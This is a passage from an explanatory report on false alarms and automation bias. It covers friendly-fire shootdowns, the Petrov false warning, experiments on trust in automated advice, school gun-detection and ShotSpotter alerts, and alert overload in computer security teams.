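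The false report of a descent also reached the public. Crowe first said that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour. The ship's recordings allowed investigators to correct the official account within weeks. If they had had only the crew's recollections, the dive might have remained the accepted explanation.

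### Two jets taken for missiles in 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced the release of the Navy's investigation a year later in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

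The Gettysburg's crew had more reason to expect missiles than the Patriot crews of 2003, because Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier group. But the ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network US forces use to share aircraft positions, had both failed intermittently during the deployment. The sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working.

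The Gettysburg's sailors did not know that their ship's IFF equipment was faulty, and this was probably decisive. A crew who trust their equipment will be suspicious of a jet that doesn't identify itself, but if they know the equipment is faulty, the missing identification means almost nothing, because a friendly jet and a missile would look the same. The Tornado's crew had likewise been unaware of a fault in their transponder. In both cases, a simple warning that the check had failed might have prevented the shootdown.

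Other sources of information were also poor that night. A helicopter landing had forced the Gettysburg to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Some people called for the crew to cease fire, but others ignored or didn't hear them. The ship had worked with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had not helped to plan that day's air strikes.

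Investigators concluded that the captain made the wrong decision given the information available, though they acknowledged that some of the causes were outside his control. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they found the shoot-down entirely avoidable. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, so a second cruiser checking the same jet might have made the same error.

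### The Gulf war of 2026

US forces have lost at least three aircraft, and perhaps four, to friendly fire in the war with Iran. As of early December 2026, no public investigation had explained any of these losses. The first three were F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait on 2 March local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that more information would follow when it became available.

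CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reported in June that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had hit the aircraft, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery like Patriot. If the report is right, the main questions are what the Kuwaiti pilot saw and what ground controllers had said, and the lessons of 2003 may apply only partly.

The possible fourth loss is an F-16 that went down near Oman on 4 December, whose pilot survived. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter hit it. La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán*, citing the New York Times, reports that a second F-16 may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile and locked onto the first F-16 without realising it.

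Evidence about what downed the F-16 is still thin. US forces detected no hostile fire at the jet, but investigators are considering both friendly fire and an Iranian missile that gave almost no warning. Iran's armed forces blamed another US F-16, while the Iranian news agency Mehr credited Iran's army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*. Each side has reasons to prefer particular explanations, so their statements add little evidence.

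In IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), an anonymous US official gave a more general reason to expect such errors: pilots protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz have to fly close to drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what". The official also said that near misses between friendly forces are common. Three or four losses are too few to estimate an error rate, but a log of every time a pilot nearly fired at a friendly aircraft could show which situations cause confusion.

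### The officer who doubted the satellites

The best-known case of someone rejecting a false warning occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rising missiles.

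Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles made little sense as the start of one. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they couldn't see beyond the horizon and would have detected an attack only several minutes after the satellites did. He made his decision within about five minutes, when the lack of radar detections was still weak evidence against an attack.

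The small number of missiles was therefore his strongest evidence. Suppose an officer thinks an attack and a fault are equally likely, that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all faults would produce a similar number. Seeing five missiles then lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 2%. The one-in-100 estimate is the weak point, because a small first salvo against Soviet command posts was conceivable.

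Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. The alert contained a detail that fitted a fault better than an attack. He could reject the alert without exposing himself to a missile seconds away. He was also an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses. If he had been wrong, his superiors would still have had other warning sources, but less time to use them.

The account relies heavily on what Petrov remembered years later. His success doesn't show that officers should generally follow their instincts. An officer who dismissed every alert would also have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too. Petrov's reasoning is more useful than the outcome because he asked whether the alert looked like one a real attack would produce.

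### How much do people defer to a machine?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested whether knowledge of AI changes how people use its advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a simulated military task. Participants gave a first answer and could then change it. Some got no advice, and others got a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

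The experiment measured how often people switched their answers. Because the AI's advice was sometimes wrong, the results could separate useful reliance from two kinds of error. Someone who abandons a correct answer because an AI suggests a wrong one shows automation bias. Someone who keeps a wrong answer despite correct AI advice may have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. The group without advice showed how often people switched anyway.

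People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among those with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. People were more likely to accept advice when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as competent, and less likely when they were very confident in themselves.

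The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff more likely to accept its mistakes. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and they may also have differed in education, age or interest in technology. A trial that randomly gave some recruits a course on how the system fails would provide better evidence.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Air-defence crews have far more practice, but they also act under orders, fear for their own lives and follow a doctrine about when to trust the equipment. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their equipment partly as a matter of policy. The experiment can't show how strongly such training affects people.

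Another difference is that participants formed their own view before seeing any advice, which may make the experiment understate the problem. The Patriot crew's display showed the track as an anti-radiation missile from the start, so they had no unprompted judgement to compare with the computer's. The direction of the findings probably applies to real crews better than the size of the effects does, and the experiment is weak grounds for predicting how often a trained crew would fire by mistake.

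Experience alone does not stop professionals from acting on false warnings. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Other instruments showed a normal engine, but every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. The sailors on the Vincennes who reported that the airliner was descending may have made a similar mistake. But an aircraft can usually fly safely with one engine shut down, so the pilots had good reason to act on weaker evidence than a missile crew should.

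Better displays can help operators judge when to trust an automated system. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots with an automated aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who could see how the system's confidence in its own advice was changing stalled less often than those who saw only its general reliability. A Patriot display could similarly show whether a track barely or easily meets the criteria for a missile.

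Displaying confidence figures would help only if the figures were accurate and the crew had time to read them. Crews could practise with recorded tracks of friendly aircraft that the system once misclassified, mixed with real missile tracks and replayed at full speed. Commanders could use the share of friendly tracks fired on as an error rate for the crew and software together, which they can't get from testing the software alone.

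## Gun and gunshot alerts sent to police

Schools and cities use software that detects guns in camera footage and gunshots in street noise, and its alerts can bring armed police within minutes. Like an air-defence crew, the officers may have only seconds to decide whether someone is about to shoot. They often know even less about the evidence than such a crew does, because a dispatcher gives them only a short summary.

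### Detecting a gun on camera

Camera gun detection uses a building's existing security cameras. The software labels each object in a video frame as, for example, a dog, a person or a gun, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). When it finds a probable gun, it sends the images to a human reviewer.

More than 600 US schools use gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have connected it to over 7,000 cameras. At 15 frames a second, a rate Omnilert quotes for its software, those cameras would produce about 9 billion frames a day, and hardly any would show a gun. If the software classified each frame separately, an error rate of one in a billion would still cause about nine false alarms a day.

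Suppliers differ in who reviews a detection before the police are notified. At ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, reviewers work in the company's own operations centre. Their screens stay blank until the software detects a possible gun, and they confirm it before anyone alerts the school or the police. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the images first and forward any that might show a gun to the school district, whose safety office either cancels the alert or notifies the police.

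Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software had flagged (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

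As Matthews points out, some of the forwarded alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so it doesn't follow that 99% of them were false. But real guns are rare in schools, so most of the rest were probably harmless. Lon Engel, a lawyer who is suing the district and Omnilert, told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over 165 schools, that would be one per school every two weeks, so a principal would get very little practice handling them.

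### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, 16, while he was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that he had a gun. Omnilert's reviewer approved the alert and forwarded it. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

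| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert arrives |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Many of the officers had their guns drawn, according to IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit. They made Allen and his friends kneel, then handcuffed and searched all four, but found no gun.

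The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the inspector general's investigation. Investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and to an object that extended slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag itself. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused the video to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", the investigators wrote. The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

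The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, which the officer forwarded to the precinct. The cancellation had gone to the alert's original recipients, but it couldn't update a screenshot. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. By the time the first officer arrived, the call was for "a suspicious person with a weapon", which presented a software result as fact, as in the cargo case.

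The district's rules gave the safety office sole responsibility for validating alerts. Principals received them only "for awareness", but any recipient could start an armed response by calling the police. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% with three recipients and about 26% with 15. Extra reviewers can make a system safer when several people must agree before police are sent, but here each extra recipient was another person who could send them by mistake.

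One of the police department's own officers had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first patrol car arrived. Engel has asked why none of the police recipients told the officers on their way to the school that it had been cancelled. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and didn't examine it before drawing their guns.

The school system's account and the lawsuit differ on the principal's role. Engel describes her as overriding the cancellation, while the school system says she didn't know about it. The inspector general's account of the phone display fits the school system's version, but no court has yet ruled on the claims.

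### Whether the system worked

Omnilert told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The superintendent said much the same. County councilman Julian Jones responded by asking how police ended up pointing guns at a child over a bag of Doritos.

Omnilert is right about its part of the process, at least for the first two minutes. The company forwards anything that could be a firearm because it considers a missed gun the worst outcome. That justifies a low threshold for showing someone a picture, but not for sending armed officers. The district's safety staff applied a stricter standard and quickly reached the right decision.

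But the design also includes the messages and how they are displayed, and the inspector general found that these made the cancellation easy to miss. In November 2026, after the students sued, Omnilert apologised to them and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its software could not ensure this once the image had left the system.

Automatic dispatch could have made the Kenwood incident worse. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify a gun in as little as three seconds, and that the system can trigger a response, including a call to police, two seconds later. Its staff approved the Kenwood alert, so police would have been on their way before the district's reviewers had finished checking it.

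The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district had no attendance logs to show that administrators had received the original training. But training only works if people remember it under stress. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes would probably have stopped the Kenwood response even if the principal had made the same mistake.

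Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race. That doesn't rule out bias, because the software could misidentify objects more often against dark skin without receiving any information about race. Comparing false alert rates between students of different races would be a better test. Even if the detector were fair, the adults might have reacted differently to white teenagers.

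### False alarms and a missed gun at other schools

Omnilert issued another alert in Baltimore County in November 2025, at Parkville High School. Students had to move while police investigated and were then allowed to resume their activities, according to Hoodline (2025), which cites the local station WBAL-TV.

At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's human reviewers should have caught the error. The principal later asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, the reviewers saw the same misleading pose that the software flagged.

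Omnilert's software also missed a real gun in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before killing himself. The software was running, but Omnilert told Undark that the gun was not visible to any camera using it. Lowering the detection threshold would have made no difference. A two-minute review would have taken much longer than the shooting. This is the best argument for fast alerts, although even an instant alert would have left little time to act.

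It is hard to say how well these systems work overall. Beidi Dong, a criminologist, told Undark that the detection algorithms perform well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in real settings. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total combines real and fake guns and excludes false alarms. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year study of weapons detection in schools that the state began in 2025. The study's published reports will leave out information about individual schools, so parents won't learn their own school's error rate from them.

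### Locating a bang

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones mounted around a city. Its maker, SoundThinking, says it alerts police in under 60 seconds. The system works out where a bang came from by comparing when it reached different microphones. If microphones A and B record it at times $t_A$ and $t_B$, then

$$d_B - d_A = c\,(t_B - t_A)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their distances from the source and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second. If A records the bang half a second before B, the source is about 170 metres closer to A. Many places fit that description, and together they form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source should be where the two cross. Echoes cause errors, because a sound that reaches a microphone off a wall has travelled further than the direct distance.

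Software then classifies the bang as a probable gunshot or as something else, such as a firework or a backfiring car. A human reviewer at the company listens to the recording before police receive the alert. The reviewer may well notice things the software missed, but if a firework sounds very much like a pistol, both could mistake it for a gunshot.

### Unconfirmed alerts in Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) covers every ShotSpotter alert that the city's police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Police responded to 50,176 alerts, about 97 a day, and found evidence of a gun-related offence after 9.1% of them, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. The records appear to have been incomplete, as NBC Chicago gives a figure of 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome.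 Counting only those alerts would raise the share with evidence to about 11%.

SoundThinking, by contrast, advertises 97% accuracy. The two figures differ so much because they treat unconfirmed alerts differently. If someone fires a revolver into the air at 3 a.m. and walks away, officers may find nothing, because a revolver doesn't eject its cartridge cases. Other guns do, but the cases can land in long grass, or the shooter can pick them up. Such an alert is correct but counts among the 91% without evidence.

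SoundThinking's figure has the opposite weakness because it relies largely on police departments reporting errors to the company. If officers respond to a firework and find an empty street, they have no particular reason to report a mistake, so the alert is likely to count as accurate. If both figures applied to the same alerts, about 9% would be confirmed, 3% would be known errors, and the cause of the remaining 88% would be unknown.

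The true precision depends on how often officers find evidence after real gunfire. If $s$ is that share, and officers never find evidence after a false alert, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.091}{s}$$

Only 18% of Chicago's alerts were correct if officers find evidence after half of all real shootings, and 46% were correct if they find it after one in five. For 97% to be correct, officers would have to find evidence after only about 9% of real shootings. That seems low, but casings are small and many alerts come at night, so it can't be ruled out.

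The Chicago findings show that most responses produced no evidence police could use, but not how many of the detected sounds were gunshots. Critics sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, EFF (2021), a digital rights group, took the findings as an indication that the technology was inaccurate as well as ineffective.

A study in Durham, North Carolina, gives a better clue. Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* separates gunshot notifications by source:

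| Source | Share of all notifications | Share of confirmed gunshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShotSpotter only | 54% | 26% |
| Emergency (911) call only | 28% | 40% |
| Both | 15% | 34% |

A report from a caller alone was about three times as likely to be confirmed as one from ShotSpotter alone, and a report from both was nearly five times as likely (the last column divided by the one before it). A neighbour's call is fairly independent of ShotSpotter, because the neighbour may have seen a gun, a flash or someone running.

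If almost all the joint reports were real, and officers found evidence equally easily in every case, only about a fifth of the ShotSpotter-only alerts would have been gunfire. The true share is probably higher, because callers can tell officers where to look and people are more likely to call about a shooting that leaves a victim or a broken window. A city could get a firmer answer by sending a dedicated team to search a random sample of alert locations in daylight and testing how often that team finds planted casings.

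### When alerts influence stops and searches

Only 1,056 of the Chicago alerts, about 2%, appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop, in which police briefly detain someone they suspect of a crime. But the inspector general found that the technology had changed how some officers treated residents where alerts were common. The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned* reports that it affected officers' general impression of those areas. Some officers cited an area's frequent alerts to explain why they had stopped or patted down a person, even when there was no new alert.

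Because so many alerts are unconfirmed, an officer who remembers each one as a shooting may overestimate the amount of gunfire. If a neighbourhood has 100 alerts in a year and police find evidence after nine, the officer's estimate may be several times too high, and the officer will rarely get evidence that corrects it. A neighbourhood with just as much gunfire but no microphones has no alerts. According to The Hill, Chicago had deployed the system mainly in Black and brown communities, so any overestimate would mostly affect their residents.

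Even a correct alert is weak evidence against any one person. If 20 people are within the area an alert covers and one of them fired, each has a 5% chance of being the shooter, based on the alert alone. The chance is lower if the shooter may have already left.

### Response times, arrests and lives

The strongest argument for gunshot detection is that people often don't call the police when they hear shots. SoundThinking says more than 80% of shooting incidents are never reported. Someone shot on an empty street may then wait a long time for help.

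Estimates like this often come from comparing sensor alerts with emergency calls, which counts every false alert as an unreported shooting. The argument may still hold despite this error. If only 200 of 1,000 alerts had a matching emergency call, 80% of shootings would appear to be unreported. If half of the other 800 alerts were fireworks, 400 of the 600 real shootings, or 67%, would still have gone unreported.

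SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* also cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that the system saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago. At the alert rate of 2020 and 2021, that would be one life for roughly every 400 alerts. Sending a patrol car to 400 places to save one person is easily worthwhile, even if most of the trips find nothing. The company made a similar argument against an audit in New York, writing that the city's auditors had measured the wrong thing by ignoring how quickly police learn of gunfire and how many lives this saves (SoundThinking, 2024).

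The Durham results make a large benefit less likely, at least in that city. Of 52 serious incidents, 50 produced an emergency call and 26 produced a ShotSpotter alert, so the system was the only source for at most two. It could still have helped in others by alerting police before anyone called. The median police response was 1.2 minutes faster, which could matter to someone who is bleeding heavily.

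Most other evaluations also find that police respond faster. Duke Law's *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) found that officers in the North Carolina city reached ShotSpotter alerts notably faster than incidents reported only by an emergency call. Pittsburgh's controller found that responses were about 63% faster on average, but that arrests did not surge and gun incidents did not fall significantly, TribLive reports. Eric Piza's research in Kansas City and Chicago, described in Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime*, also found faster responses without gains in public safety.

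Detroit's results are more disputed. Blake (2026), in *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, argues that the system there did not help police respond to more gunfire, arrive sooner or find more evidence. Researchers who obtained the police department's records told BridgeDetroit that they had found two arrests between February 2018 and November 2022. The police chief has cited figures of 78 and 256, but for a later period, after the system had expanded, so both the researchers' count and the chief's could be right. One of the researchers called the evidence on lives saved inconclusive at best, though some studies suggest that victims reach hospital sooner.

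Extra alerts also take officers away from other emergencies. If each of Chicago's 97 daily alerts occupied two officers for 20 minutes, the alerts would take up about 65 officer-hours a day. After Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024, police reached other top-priority emergencies an average of 4.2 minutes sooner in areas that had had sensors, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*.

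SoundThinking objects that this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the company is right that it can't prove the shutdown was the cause. Changes in staffing or crime could have had the same effect. The comparison also leaves out the people the system is meant to help, who are shot where nobody calls for help. Chicago could use hospital and ambulance records to check whether gunshot victims have waited longer for care since the shutdown.

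## Alert overload in computer security teams

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed computer security analysts for *99% False Positives* and found that some teams of fewer than 20 analysts receive more than 100,000 alerts a day. Chicago's police, by comparison, responded to about 97 gunshot alerts a day. Split evenly, 100,000 alerts come to over 5,000 per analyst, or more than ten a minute in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can read that fast, so software has to combine or discard most of them. Acting on a false alarm can be expensive for these teams, but the bigger danger is probably missing a true alert among the false ones.

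### From a log entry to a locked account

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. Sensors log events such as sign-ins, network connections and new programs. Detection software compares the logs with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, or looks for behaviour that is unusual for a particular user or machine. When it finds something, it issues an alert. A central system combines related alerts and puts them in a queue.

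Suppose an alert shows that someone signed in to an accountant's work account from Brazil at 3 a.m. During triage, the first review of an alert, an analyst might check whether the accountant is travelling, whether the account is also active in the London office, and what happened after the sign-in. The analyst then either closes the alert, in which case it may never be reviewed again, or passes it to a senior colleague. If the colleague finds signs of a break-in, the team declares an incident and locks the account or cuts the accountant's laptop off from the network.

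Many organisations hire an outside company to monitor their security alerts. Its analysts often have no authority to disconnect anything, so they report to the customer, who decides. An engineer at one such company told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts there send customers a lot of alarms because they are afraid of not reporting something. This protects the analysts from blame, but it moves part of the overload to the customer.

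### Why the false-positive rate has to be tiny

In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the case of a small office with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each affects 10 records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. The usual formula for precision then gives these results:

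| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

The detector in the last row catches every attack and correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless activity. If each event consists of ten records, the office has 100,000 events a day, and the detector raises about 100 false alarms alongside its two true ones. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise about one false alarm a day. Sensitivity again matters much less than the false-positive rate, as the second row shows.

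Axelsson compared this standard with published tests. Several detectors flagged harmless events ten to a thousand times more often than it allows, though the best came close to meeting it. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic still applies, and a large company now logs far more than a million records a day.

Axelsson's estimate of how many false alarms a person will tolerate has weaker support than other parts of the argument. He suggested that most people would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on research in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

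The base rate in Axelsson's example was also a guess, but some real data now exists. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, during which the organisation suffered 11 successful attacks, or one for about every 10 million alerts. The precision was probably higher than one in 10 million, because one attack can set off many alerts and some alerts correctly report attacks that failed. But even if each successful attack set off 1,000 alerts, only about 1 alert in 10,000 would have come from a successful attack.

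### Correct alerts about harmless activity

The "99%" in Alahmadi and colleagues' title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other estimates vary widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites industry reports in which only 40 to 45% of alerts are false.

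Part of the disagreement is about what counts as false. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently report events that never happened and 2 disagreed. They also interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was set to detect but the activity was legitimate. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

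For example, one rule flags outdated versions of Java, which attackers can exploit. The rule identifies them correctly, but many companies knowingly keep old versions because other software needs them. One company sells fold-down side tables called "drop tables". Each sale sets off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

Both kinds of alert are false positives because there is no threat, like the alarms that cat litter sets off at ports. Engineers can fix a false alarm by improving the detector, but analysts need information about the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. At one SOC, analysts spent time investigating a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool. Colleagues had installed it without telling them, and the network team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

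The interviews are good evidence that this distinction matters to analysts, but they can't show how common each kind of alert is across the industry, because managers chose whom to put forward for interview and five of the seven SOCs were in the United Kingdom.

### The alert that Target didn't follow up

In late 2013, attackers stole 40 million payment card records and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. Target had recently bought a malware detector from FireEye. The detector raised an alert on 30 November, when the attackers installed software to carry the card data out of Target's network. A security team in Bangalore passed the alert to headquarters in Minneapolis, where staff didn't follow it up.

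The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, says the attackers began moving the stolen data out of Target's network on 2 December, which left Target about two days to stop the theft. Target started investigating only on 12 December, after the Justice Department warned it.

Alert fatigue may explain why Target didn't immediately follow up on a malware alert during its data breach, but the public evidence can't settle the question. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and two security experts thought Target probably received hundreds like it every day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. According to the Senate report, staff may have taken the alert for a false positive. Target said its team had evaluated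 the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. That decision could have been a poor judgement about one alert or a habit formed by thousands of earlier ones.

Commentators also disagreed about how much blame Target deserved. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, called the attack preventable and faulted the company's response. One expert in the Inquirer article thought it unfair to portray Target as incompetent because a company its size gets so many alerts.

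Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November, but there is no public sign that anyone at Target connected this with the FireEye alert. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of FireEye's generic alerts was real, and that the antivirus software also flagged half of the infected servers but only 1% of the healthy ones. The two alerts together would then raise the probability of an infection from 1% to about 34%, high enough to justify checking the server immediately.

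### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The effect of false alarms is easier to measure in a laboratory. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while reporting whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some had no alarm for the gauge, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was sometimes wrong. In the group with many false alarms, the alarm sounded in all 40 trials with a real problem and in 32 of the 40 without one, so 56% of alarms were correct.

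These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, so they weren't ignoring them. They had probably started checking the gauge before they answered, as a designer would want someone with an unreliable alarm to do. But they were worse at telling real problems from normal readings than students with no alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent.

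In an experiment described in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots acted on fewer traffic alerts as false alerts became more likely, but they got better at their other task, perhaps because they stopped looking up at every alert. Ignoring a false alert at least saves the time needed to check it.

Air traffic control is the best-known exception to this "cry wolf" effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from live operations at five facilities, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert appeared.

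Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated a higher share of nuisance alerts: 62% for the same kind of warning and 91% for low-altitude warnings. They based their estimate on how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded. This method might count a true alert as a nuisance if a tired controller ignored it, so the 2009 study is better evidence about fatigue.

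The controllers probably had an advantage because they were already watching the aircraft. They learned little from an alert and could judge it at a glance. A SOC analyst usually learns of an event from the alert and may need half an hour to investigate it, so analysts are much more tempted to ignore alerts.

How people respond to false alarms also depends on whether they understand why the alarms happened. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested collision warnings on 64 drivers in a simulator. For two of the groups, only 5 of 17 warnings were necessary. One group received unnecessary warnings at random, and these drivers trusted and responded to the system less. The other group received them in situations that looked risky, such as a car parking ahead, and these drivers continued to trust and obey the system. If analysts react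 in the same way, false alerts with an obvious harmless cause should reduce their trust and responsiveness less than false alerts they can't explain.

That is still an extrapolation from drivers. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents an open platform for experiments on security analysts, notes that researchers had published few such experiments. Even analysts who never tire of false alarms may miss attacks because attacks are rare, just as people searching images miss rare items.

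### Combining, suppressing and ranking alerts

Software can shorten the queue of alerts before an analyst sees it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods in a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. The simulator records every attack, so researchers can count the missed ones, a number that real security operations centers don't know.

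Grouping attaches each alert to the person or machine it concerns and keeps a running risk score for each of them. If an account has risk $r$ and a new alert has weight $w$, the new risk is

$$1 - (1-r)(1-w)$$

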